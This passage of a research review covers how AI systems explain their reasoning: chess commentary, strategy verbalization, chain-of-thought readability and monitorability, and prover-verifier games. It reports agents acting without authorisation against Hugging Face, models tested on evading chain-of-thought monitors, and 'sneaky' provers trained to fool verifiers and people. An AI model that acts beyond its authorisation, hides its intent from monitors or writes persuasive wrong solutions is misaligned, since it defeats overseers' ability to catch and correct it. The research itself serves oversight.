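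Only two of the six tasks involve explaining chess to people. On the commentary task, GPT-4o's rating was also the training reward, so a higher score partly reflects the model learning what GPT-4o rates highly. However, both versions had the same reward, and LLAMIA's commentary also had more words in common with human commentary, with a BLEU-2 score of 58.0 against 33.2. In a small study, 12 players rated 1700 or higher preferred LLAMIA's commentary in 72 per cent of 180 comparisons. They saw a bigger difference in strategic insight than in accuracy. The study didn't test whether the commentary helped them understand the games better or play better afterwards.

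At least in LLAMIA, a stronger engine also led to commentary that was judged better. The commentary score was 0.52 with a Leela network rated about 2000, and it rose with each stronger network to 0.75 with BT4.

### Describing a strategy that someone else can play

Text can give a player nearly everything they need if the task is narrow enough. In the puzzle experiment by Cui and colleagues, the language model o3 came close to Stockfish's result with the help of a tree of Stockfish's moves. But a tree in computer notation is hard for people to read, so the team asked language models to turn it into a short description that another player could follow. They call this task strategy verbalization.

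A complete strategy assigns a move to every position that could arise, which is too much to describe, so the tree covers only the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn. In a puzzle where the player moves three times, the opponent replies twice. With about 35 legal replies each time, there are about 1,225 (35²) possible sequences of replies, of which the pruned tree includes nine.

To test a description, the researchers gave it to a player and made the opponent's replies as damaging as they could:

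1. The player reads the description and makes a move.
2. Stockfish picks the opponent's three strongest replies.
3. The player answers each of them, and Stockfish evaluates the results.
4. Play continues from the reply that the player handled worst, until the puzzle ends.

The final score converts Stockfish's evaluation c, in centipawns, into a chance of winning:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

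An advantage of 300 centipawns, for example, becomes a 75 per cent chance of winning. This test catches descriptions that work only if the opponent plays the expected moves. A player who has memorised the main line does well until the opponent departs from it.

The table shows how two language models scored with different descriptions. "Revised" means the writer criticised and rewrote its own text up to three times.

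| Description | o3 playing | gpt-oss-120b playing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 20% |
| By o3, from the tree | 81% | 58% |
| By o3, from the tree, revised | 85% | 65% |
| By o3, from a list of themes | 65% | 48% |
| By gpt-oss-120b, from the tree | 80% | 62% |
| By gpt-oss-120b, from the tree, revised | 68% | 53% |
| By gpt-oss-120b, from a list of themes | 52% | 25% |

o3's revised descriptions were as useful to o3 as the tree itself. For the weaker gpt-oss-120b they may have been slightly better than the tree, at 65 per cent against 60, though results varied by several points between runs. Revision helped only when the writer knew enough chess. When gpt-oss-120b revised its own work, the descriptions became longer and often wrong.

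Advice built only from concepts was much weaker. From words such as "fork" or "king safety", a player learns what sort of idea to look for, but not which piece to move where. Descriptions that gpt-oss-120b wrote from themes made o3 play worse than it did without help. In one puzzle, both models used the themes to advise capturing with the queen, when the only legal capture was by the king. o3's theme-based descriptions helped gpt-oss-120b a good deal, but the researchers found that o3 had added some concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess.

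### What thirty people did with the advice

Cui and colleagues also recruited 30 university students, most of whom had online ratings. Each student played 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics, ten without advice, ten with the book's solution shown and ten with a description o3 had written from the tree. The researchers rotated the puzzles so that each appeared in all three conditions. They scored o3 the same way for comparison. Stockfish's best play would earn 0.722.

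| Advice | People, most damaging of three replies | o3, most damaging of three replies | People, main line only | o3, main line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.452 | 0.480 |
| Written by a person | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.646 |
| Written by o3 | 0.513 | 0.619 | 0.604 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of advice helped people. Under the harder test, human-written advice raised their score by 0.094 and o3's advice raised it by 0.076, a small difference for a trial of this size. When o3 was the player, its own advice helped more than the human-written advice. Testing both kinds on a language model would therefore have favoured o3's advice, which helped people slightly less.

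When the opponent played only the main line, the order for people also reversed, with o3's descriptions raising their score by 0.152 and the book's by 0.121. o3 itself played the main line perfectly when given its own description. The researchers suggest that o3's descriptions convey the main line well but prepare people less well for other replies.

For one of the puzzles, the book explains in a single sentence that White gives up the queen temporarily and regains it with a knight fork, winning a piece overall. o3's version lists three possible replies with a move against each, and calls the knight that the queen captures on d5 a pawn. The book's reader has one idea to recognise on the board, rather than a list to match against what the opponent does. This could explain why people did better with the book when the opponent left the main line, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

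The advice stayed on the screen while people played, so the trial didn't test whether it was instructive.

### Whether a sound move makes a sound explanation

Bhaskar and colleagues argue that the quality of an explanation depends on the quality of the move it explains, and they use playing strength as a stand-in for accuracy. This makes sense when the reader wants to know what to play, since a persuasive argument for a blunder does harm. But an explanation can recommend the right move even when much of the rest of it is wrong.

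In about 30 per cent of ordinary positions, QUEEN recommended a good move and supported it with a line that contained a mistake. When the first move was sound, the rest of the line was also sound 69 per cent of the time for QUEEN and 71 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol. QUEEN chooses better moves than GPT-5.6-Sol, a much weaker player, but its account of what follows is only about as reliable. The comparison is rough, because the models were right about different positions and their lines may differ in length.

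A description can also contain false statements that don't change any of the moves. In one analysis that the team prints, QUEEN's text describes Black's knight on f8 as "still on its starting square", though Black's knights start on b8 and g8. For one of the puzzles that Cui and colleagues reproduce, o3's answer gives the correct move for Black, a king capture on d6, but calls the captured rook a knight. A player who follows this advice gets full marks for the move. Scoring descriptions by the moves they lead to works well for finding missing information, but it can't detect a false reason for a correct move.

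Training a model on the move alone has the same weakness. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, gave Stockfish's main lines to a language model and told it to write as though it were discovering the solution for itself. They trained a small model, C1, on these texts and then rewarded it only for finding the right first move. C1 solved 48.1 per cent of 900 puzzles, up from almost none before training, while the model that had written its examples solved 40.8 per cent without Stockfish's help. In a smaller test, a model trained on examples written without the pretence of discovery scored 16.3 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for one trained on examples written with it.

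Stockfish found its moves by searching, but the writer of C1's training texts already had the answer, so the texts don't faithfully describe how Stockfish found the moves. C1 still learned from them. On the hardest puzzles, its accuracy fell from 26 to 22 per cent after training that rewarded correct moves. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning for these puzzles doesn't capture why the moves work, so the reward has little useful reasoning to reinforce. With 100 puzzles at that level, the drop could also be chance.

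A more direct approach is to check each claim in an explanation. In *GameCommBench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) split commentary into single statements and the logical links between them, such as "the knight is pinned, so the pawn is safe". A language model then checked whether each statement and link held in the game at that moment. Human annotators agreed with about 81 per cent of its verdicts on the links. On average, 25 per cent of the analytical claims by six AI models passed, compared with 78 per cent for human commentators. These figures combine chess, Go, football, basketball and a video game, so they don't show how large the difference is in chess alone.

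More time to think helped some models considerably. On a sample of chess and Go positions, Gemini-3.1-Pro's share of supported claims rose from 21 to 53 per cent at its highest thinking setting, and GPT-5.4's rose from 25 to 36 per cent, while Claude-Sonnet-4.5's barely changed. In the full benchmark, the human commentators' longest chains of sound reasoning were slightly shorter than those of the best model, GPT-5.4, but far more of what the commentators said was true.

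## Reasoning text trained only for correct answers

The extra thinking that helped Gemini-3.1-Pro comment on chess and Go is a chain of thought. Developers train models to write such text largely by rewarding the final answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training shapes the text only indirectly, through what the text contributes to a rewarded answer.

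The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 outputs, and each output i with reward r_i gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and four of the 16 are correct, each correct output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes all the text in the correct outputs more likely, including words that contributed nothing, such as a stray Chinese phrase in an English solution. Over thousands of questions, phrases unrelated to success should become more likely about as often as they become less likely, while phrases that tend to accompany correct answers keep becoming more likely.

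The method also penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. But DeepSeek replaced that earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed any drift but did not force the model to keep the language it started with.

Odd passages can therefore survive because they help or because they do no harm. A developer could remove harmless ones without losing any accuracy.

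### The language reward in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero without any worked examples, because the team suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and for following a fixed format that separated the reasoning from the answer. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its outputs grew longer, and it checked and revised its work more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

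For the next model, R1, the company began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a language-consistency reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

This is a simple objective for making the reasoning readable to someone who knows one language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, using another language for 5 per cent of the words lowers the reward by 0.05. Switching languages that much still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than five percentage points.

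DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model's reasoning gradually became less consistent in language. With it, consistency stayed stable, accuracy in mathematics was about the same, and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding performance because people prefer the more readable text.

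This experiment is valuable because few others compare the same training with and without a reward for readability, but it is limited. It used a smaller model than the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and only one benchmark for each subject. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the small loss could be chance. The reward also measures only the choice of language, so nonsense written in English would get full marks.

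*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy rose when the researchers removed their language reward, but the model then answered every question in English. A person who reads no English would get a more accurate answer but couldn't read the explanation.

### Whether mixing languages helps the answer

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for the stage of training when models begin to mix languages. They gave a family of models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. The base model mixed languages on 14.8 per cent of them, and a version trained on human-written answers and human preferences did so on 8.8 per cent. QwQ-32B-Preview, a version trained with rewards for correct answers, mixed languages on 77.4 per cent, though only about 4 per cent of its output was in the other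 language. It almost never switched when the same problems were in English.

In another model, language mixing increased during training, and mixed-language outputs did better than single-language outputs to the same question. This would be expected if mixing helps, but problem difficulty could complicate that interpretation. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder tasks, and mostly in the reasoning rather than the final answer.

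When Li and colleagues blocked English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some of the switches to English seem to add precision. The English word "undefined" is a single unit of text for the model, while two Chinese alternatives each take two units and are more ambiguous. But on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, blocking English raised accuracy. The model had learned to switch languages, which usually helped, but it also switched where its Chinese reasoning was stronger.

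Mixed-language text can thus help the model, but the 5.6 points may overstate how much readable reasoning hurts performance, because Li and colleagues took words away from a model that had already learned to rely on them. A model trained from the start to reason in Chinese could learn other ways to express the same steps. DeepSeek trained a model that way and saw a much smaller effect, although with a different model and different tests.

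Li and colleagues also found that R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9 per cent of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1 per cent, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. They think this may be because they always had the models write the most likely next word.

### Scores for readability

Mixing languages is easy to count, but text in a single language can also be hard to follow. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade how easy reasoning was to follow, from 0 to 4. A 4 means a person with the user's language skills could follow all of it, and a 0 means it is gibberish or in a different language from the question. A separate coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer.

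On difficult problems, five models, including R1, averaged between 97.3 and 99.9 per cent of the maximum score for readability and between 95.3 and 99.4 per cent for coverage. R1 scored 99.2 per cent for readability and lost some marks for occasionally switching into Chinese. Other deductions were for circular or convoluted reasoning. The judge gave much lower scores when the researchers replaced words with nonsense or switched languages at random, which showed that it could recognise bad text.

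These scores seem hard to reconcile with the title of a 2025 paper by Jose, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. The findings may differ because Emmons and colleagues graded only reasoning that led to a correct answer. A model that can't solve a problem may become confused and write badly, and they wanted to measure readability separately from ability. That choice makes sense for their purpose, but it excludes the cases where the text is probably worst. A strong language model may also follow dense reasoning that a person would give up on.

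Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether small language models could use the reasoning text of stronger ones. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models and gave the small models increasing portions of each, from the first 2 per cent to the whole text. The score is the small models' average accuracy over all lengths. It is high if each part of the reasoning brings them closer to the answer, and low if the strong model skips steps that they can't fill in.

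More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the tendency was weak, with a correlation of −0.35, or about −0.1 by the models' overall ranks. Two of the four most accurate models, Kimi-K2 and R1, came first and third for usefulness, while GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of all, ranked near the bottom. Longer reasoning was generally more useful (a correlation of 0.68), so producing text that weaker models can use may take more computing power.

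In mathematics, the small models were also better at telling which solutions were wrong when the reasoning came from a model with a high usefulness score. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

Neither team removed the hard-to-read passages to see whether the answers got worse. Their scores measure how readable or usable the text is, but not whether those passages helped the model reach its answers.

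### Four kinds of reasoning as training data

R1's reasoning is also used to train smaller models. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared the text that trains a model best with the text that people find easiest to follow. Each of their questions includes a list of dated facts about a person. In one, the model has to name the other employer Morus Hasratyan worked for while at Haigazian University.

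They trained two Llama models, with one and eight billion parameters, and two Qwen models, with 1.7 and eight billion. Each training example had a correct answer preceded by one of four kinds of text:

- R1's own reasoning, from questions it had answered correctly.
- A summary of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- An explanation that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing R1's reasoning and answer.
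- A template that a program filled in with the type of time relation and the relevant facts.

R1's reasoning led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models, all except the larger Qwen. The template led to the lowest.

The researchers then recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives the main results. The researchers call these figures medians, but values such as 3.46 look more like averages.

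| Statement or question | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| It helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| It is consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
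| How frustrated were you? | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

People rated R1's reasoning lowest on every measure of interpretability and found it the most demanding. But the experiment doesn't show that whatever makes reasoning good for a model makes it bad for people.

R1's text in this study is ordinary English. In one printed example, it goes through a French politician's career date by date, discusses whether party membership counts as a "position", and dismisses an entry about an Anglican bishop as a probable error. The template for the same question is much shorter, naming one time relation and quoting one fact. R1's reasoning shows a smaller model how to rule out each wrong answer, which the shorter texts mostly leave out, and this could be why it teaches better. Its ratings were slightly above the middle of the scale, so people found it tiring rather than incomprehensible.

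A longer paper by the same team, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), includes a control in which the models learned only the answers. It also tests a template with the wrong time relation and the wrong facts, still followed by the correct answer.

| Training text | Qwen, 1.7 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 44.7% | 82.9% |
| Correct template | 52.9% | 39.6% | 82.0% |
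| Incorrect template | 63.9% | 45.6% | 79.3% |

The correct template, which people liked best, was worse than no text. Its last place in the first study is therefore stronger evidence about this template as training material than about readability. The pattern also changes with the task, since on questions from real web searches the correct template raised the small Qwen's accuracy from 3.4 to 26.3 per cent.

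The raters didn't have to find an error or predict an answer, so their ratings don't measure comprehension. Even when answering the questions about faithfulness, they judged only whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the facts in the passage, not whether it matched the process that produced the answer, which a reader could hardly know.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) measured how well 559 people solved ten logic problems with help from a language model. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw its full reasoning before each answer, and a third saw a summary next to the answer. The summaries increased trust but left performance unchanged, so the high ratings for summaries are weak evidence that they help. With an open model that wrote at length, people who saw the full reasoning did worse than those who saw only the answer, which supports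 the complaint about long-winded text.

Bhambri and colleagues did not reward any of their models for being readable. Their study shows that the best training text was not the text people rated highest, but it can't show how much accuracy a model would lose if developers also trained it to write for people.

### Explaining separately or keeping the reasoning readable

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text only to improve performance and should produce explanations for users separately. Their results with incorrect templates support part of this argument by showing that a model can learn to give right answers after text that doesn't justify them. Separate explanations would also avoid a tradeoff between performance and clarity, because the model could reason in whatever form works best and a second model could translate for the reader. But the explanation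 may not match the reasoning, as when a chess coach explains a move that an engine chose.

Korbak and colleagues want to preserve readable reasoning for a different purpose, which is to let an automated monitor read it and raise an alarm. Because training doesn't reward the text directly, it can contain things that a model has learned to keep out of its final output, such as an intention to misbehave. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation against the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. That is a company's judgement about its own system, but it shows what developers hope to gain from monitoring. An explanation written afterwards for the user would be a poor substitute if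 it left out the evidence of misbehaviour.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model needs the reasoning text to reach its answer. Bhambri and colleagues used short look-up questions, and the larger Llama answered 82.9 per cent correctly after training without any reasoning text. On such questions, the text may have little to do with the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that on sufficiently hard problems a model has to do some of its reasoning in the text, so reading it reveals more. Results from easy questions don't show whether monitoring the text works on hard ones.

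The two proposals are partly compatible, because a developer can keep the original reasoning for monitors and write something shorter for users. The proposals conflict when less readable reasoning would make the model better or cheaper.

Training for readability can make reasoning less informative, because it rewards how the reasoning looks. Emmons and colleagues therefore advise developers not to use their scores as a training objective. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but based its harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary.

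### What developers say they do

Commercial developers already keep a model's reasoning partly separate from the text they show users. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models out of their study because the companies give outside users only summaries of the reasoning.

Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three publish some evidence about how readable the reasoning is and how often monitors catch harmful behaviour. They also report how much better monitors perform when they can see the reasoning as well as the model's actions. But the companies define and measure these differently, so outsiders can't easily compare the results. Google DeepMind reports readability on a scale from 0 to 4, like the one Emmons and colleagues used.

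OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning is a core goal of its research. But its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI says that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It is still investigating.

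Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. In tests, it still finds some reasoning that doesn't match the model's behaviour, although Davies and Bearman note that the more powerful models have been improving.

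Readable text is not enough for monitoring. If a model does more of its work internally, its text can reveal less of its reasoning even when every sentence is clear. Media reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning without text, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this.

None of these disclosures quantifies the performance lost by keeping reasoning readable. Davies and Bearman expect that models could become more efficient and capable without readable reasoning, and they worry that each company may hesitate to accept that loss unless its competitors do too. They cite a proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues that developers should publish how they weigh performance against monitoring when choosing a model's design. Davies and Bearman's own list of five things to disclose includes how well monitoring works, but not how much performance a company gave up to keep it working.

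## Training for solutions that others can check

The major AI developers have not disclosed how much performance they give up to keep reasoning readable, but Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI measured a related loss in 2024. They trained a strong model to write mathematics solutions that a much weaker model could check, and it solved fewer problems than a model they rewarded only for correct answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this loss by having one model solve each problem and another rewrite the solution. The rewriting preserved the answers, but there is little evidence so far that it made the solutions easier for people to check.

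### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call the strong model the prover and the weak model the verifier. The verifier reads a problem x and a solution z and outputs a score v(x, z), from 0 for certainly wrong to 1 for certainly right. A prover is checkable by a verifier if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
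- **Soundness:** the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that accepts everything can be complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything can be sound but not complete. Soundness covers only provers like those used in training, so a stronger or differently trained model might still fool the verifier.

A solution counts as "correct" here if its final answer matches the known one, so during training a solution with faulty working that reaches that answer by luck also counts as correct.

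No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers measured how many problems the prover solved, how well the verifier told correct solutions from incorrect ones, and how much training another prover needed to fool the verifier.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

The training method is a game in which one model plays the prover in two roles, helpful and sneaky. The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover had taken roughly a thousand times as much computing power to train, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The team split the problems in half so that the two models never trained on the same ones. Each round has four steps:

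1. Collect equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. Train a fresh copy of the verifier to score the correct solutions above the incorrect ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of the prover, giving it a random role for each problem. In the helpful role, reward solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, reward solutions that are incorrect and convince it.
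4. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round.

In one problem that OpenAI published, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The next verifier trains on errors like these, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

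The reward that worked best compares each solution with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and the verifier's scores are 2 and 1 points above their average and 1 and 2 points below it:

| Score relative to average | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Correct | 2 | −2 |
| +1 | Incorrect | −1 | 1 |
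| −1 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the third solution is correct but gets the same reward as the two incorrect ones, because the verifier gave it a below-average score for convincingness. Training therefore discourages some correct solutions that the weak model can't check, which is one way that training for checkability could reduce accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. In the helpful role, a correct solution earned its verifier score, and an incorrect one earned a penalty lower than almost every score. This reward worked less well. A very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones throughout training, apparently by their style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier also relied on style and learned little about errors. With the first reward, the two kinds were also easy to tell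 apart early on, but hardly at all by the last round.

A third version dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, which amounts to rewarding persuasion. The team deliberately continued each round until the prover got fewer than 20 per cent of its answers right. Verifiers generally became harder to fool over successive rounds, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions.

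### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

In the idealised game, the verifier chooses its strategy first, and the prover then responds as best it can in both roles. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a verifier and a helpful prover belong to an equilibrium exactly when they satisfy completeness and soundness.

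The proof uses the fact that, at an equilibrium, neither prover can earn more by changing its solutions. The helpful prover must therefore get every problem right, because otherwise it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. No incorrect solution can fool the verifier, because the sneaky prover could earn more by writing one that did.

The theorem assumes that the prover can produce any solution to any problem. Under that assumption, the prover need not lose any accuracy if the verifier is good enough, so the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy a real model would lose. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the equilibrium.

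It doesn't guarantee readable working either. A verifier that could solve every problem itself could satisfy both conditions by checking only the final answer. The game rewards clear steps only when the verifier needs them, which may partly explain why verifiers as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to check.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

The main human test used 75 contractors and 15,983 judgements. For each judgement, a contractor saw a problem with a proposed solution and had 45 seconds to decide, without a calculator or scratch paper, whether the whole solution was valid. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. They excluded problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect, and four contractors who did no better than chance.

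OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model rewarded only for correct answers as they did with less optimised solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where people would most need to check its work.

Over successive rounds of the prover-verifier game, people judged solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is good evidence that training against a weak model can keep solutions checkable by people, at least for short problems under time pressure.

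This test is weaker evidence of soundness, because its incorrect solutions came from models that were meant to give correct ones. The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions comes from the earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute for each solution. They saw each round's solutions in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If people really did catch fewer errors in the later rounds, the training made the verifier harder to fool but also produced a sneaky prover that fooled people more often.

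The same pilot provided the human evidence that a verifier as large as the prover leads to solutions that are hard to check, so that result is also uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that is similar to it, while a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all.

Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The team trained new provers purely to attack each verifier, using three different rewards. Against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the attacks succeeded after the initial round. Against one trained with a thousandth, two of the three still succeeded until the fourth round. If the method works only up to a certain gap between prover and verifier, human readers could eventually fall outside the workable range, since they don't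 get stronger as the models do.

### How large the legibility tax was

Kim and Lee put the accuracy of OpenAI's game-trained prover at 60 per cent and that of the model trained only for correct answers at 80 per cent, so the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points. OpenAI describes the same result by saying that the prover kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which would mean that the original model solved about 40 per cent of the problems.

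Kirchner and colleagues say their measurement may be too pessimistic, because the prover had to use one text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. With a private draft, it might have solved more problems and still produced a clear final version. They also compared particular stages of training. An earlier version of the correctness-only model would have been less accurate but easier to check, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

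Some of the 20 points may also come from training the model to give wrong answers half the time, in its sneaky role. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so training for one role could affect the other. The helpful prover's accuracy fell near the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that sharing one model between the roles is a possible cause.

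### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and a second to turn the first model's working into a proof that people can check. Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the solver, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then kept the solver fixed and trained a second copy of the original Llama model as a translator. The verifier was a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

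The translator also plays two roles. In the faithful role, it keeps the solver's final answer but rewrites the solution so that the verifier will accept it. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. As in the original game, the verifier trains on both kinds of text and the process repeats, here for eight rounds.

Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness so that the verifier must accept every correct solution from the prover, but the prover doesn't have to solve every problem. A student who answers six questions out of ten and proves those six clearly would meet this condition but not the original one. The change separates accuracy from checkability, which a developer needs to do to measure how much improving one reduces the other. Kim and Lee proved that the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases in which the translator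 keeps the solver's answers and both conditions hold.

They tested the models on 1,024 new grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The ordinary game lost 34.7 points compared with the solver and kept only about 27 per cent of the improvement over the untrained model, whereas OpenAI's version kept half.

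The larger loss may come from how Kim and Lee ran their experiment. They used different models and a different reinforcement learning method, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They also stopped the ordinary game at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The 34.7 points are therefore a poor estimate of the tax in other systems.

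### What the separation leaves untested

The argument for separating the two models is that a translator cannot reduce the system's accuracy if it never changes an answer. Developers could train the solver only for performance and the translator only for explanation, so they would no longer have to decide how much weight to give each goal.

This is true of accuracy, but almost by definition, because a translator that deleted all the working and copied out the final answer would also score 57.0 per cent. Showing that the conflict has disappeared would also require showing that the translated solutions are at least as easy to check as those from the ordinary game. Kim and Lee did not test this with people, and they report no score for how accurately the verifier judged translated solutions on the test problems. They found, however, that the sneaky translator needed longer to fool the verifier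 in the second round than in the first, and that faithful translations generally became shorter and better organised.

Their test of faithfulness is also easy to pass. A translation counts as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if the steps are completely different, and the instructions give the translator that answer to write on the last line.

Training can still reward a proof with a gap, as one printed example shows. The problem is to find the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator lists 42 books for yesterday and 126 for today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but answers 126. Apart from wording, the two solutions differ only in their last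 line, so a reader can't tell which is right without working out the missing step. Kim and Lee present the faithful version as shorter and more direct. A single example doesn't show how often translations omit a step.

Wrong answers are a further difficulty, since the solver got 43 per cent of the test problems wrong. In the idealised game, the faithful translator has to make the solver's answer convincing whether or not it is right. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that it is then doing the same job as the sneaky translator. In the actual training, they reversed the reward when the solver was wrong, so that convincing translations of wrong answers lost points. Reversing the reward requires problems with known answers. On a new problem, the translator may present a mistake as clearly as a correct solution.

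The experiment can't show whether separating the models prevented the accuracy loss. Kim and Lee point out that the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of the loss. The ordinary prover also had to practise giving wrong answers, while the solver never did. A better comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately first and use separate models for the helpful and sneaky roles. If the accuracy loss disappeared, a single model that writes both the reasoning and the proof might be enough.

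Harder problems would also be a harder test for the translator. It can probably follow most of a grade-school solution, but a research proof may contain steps that it can't fill in. It also receives only what the solver wrote, so it may have a problem similar to the verbalization debt in chess systems.

### AI proofs that people explained afterwards

Mathematicians divided the work in a similar way in 2026, on much harder problems. AI models found new results, computer programs checked them, and people wrote explanations, often with help from AI. The checking programs, such as Lean and Isabelle, accept a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from fixed rules. They are therefore much closer to sound than a neural network trained to recognise good solutions, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

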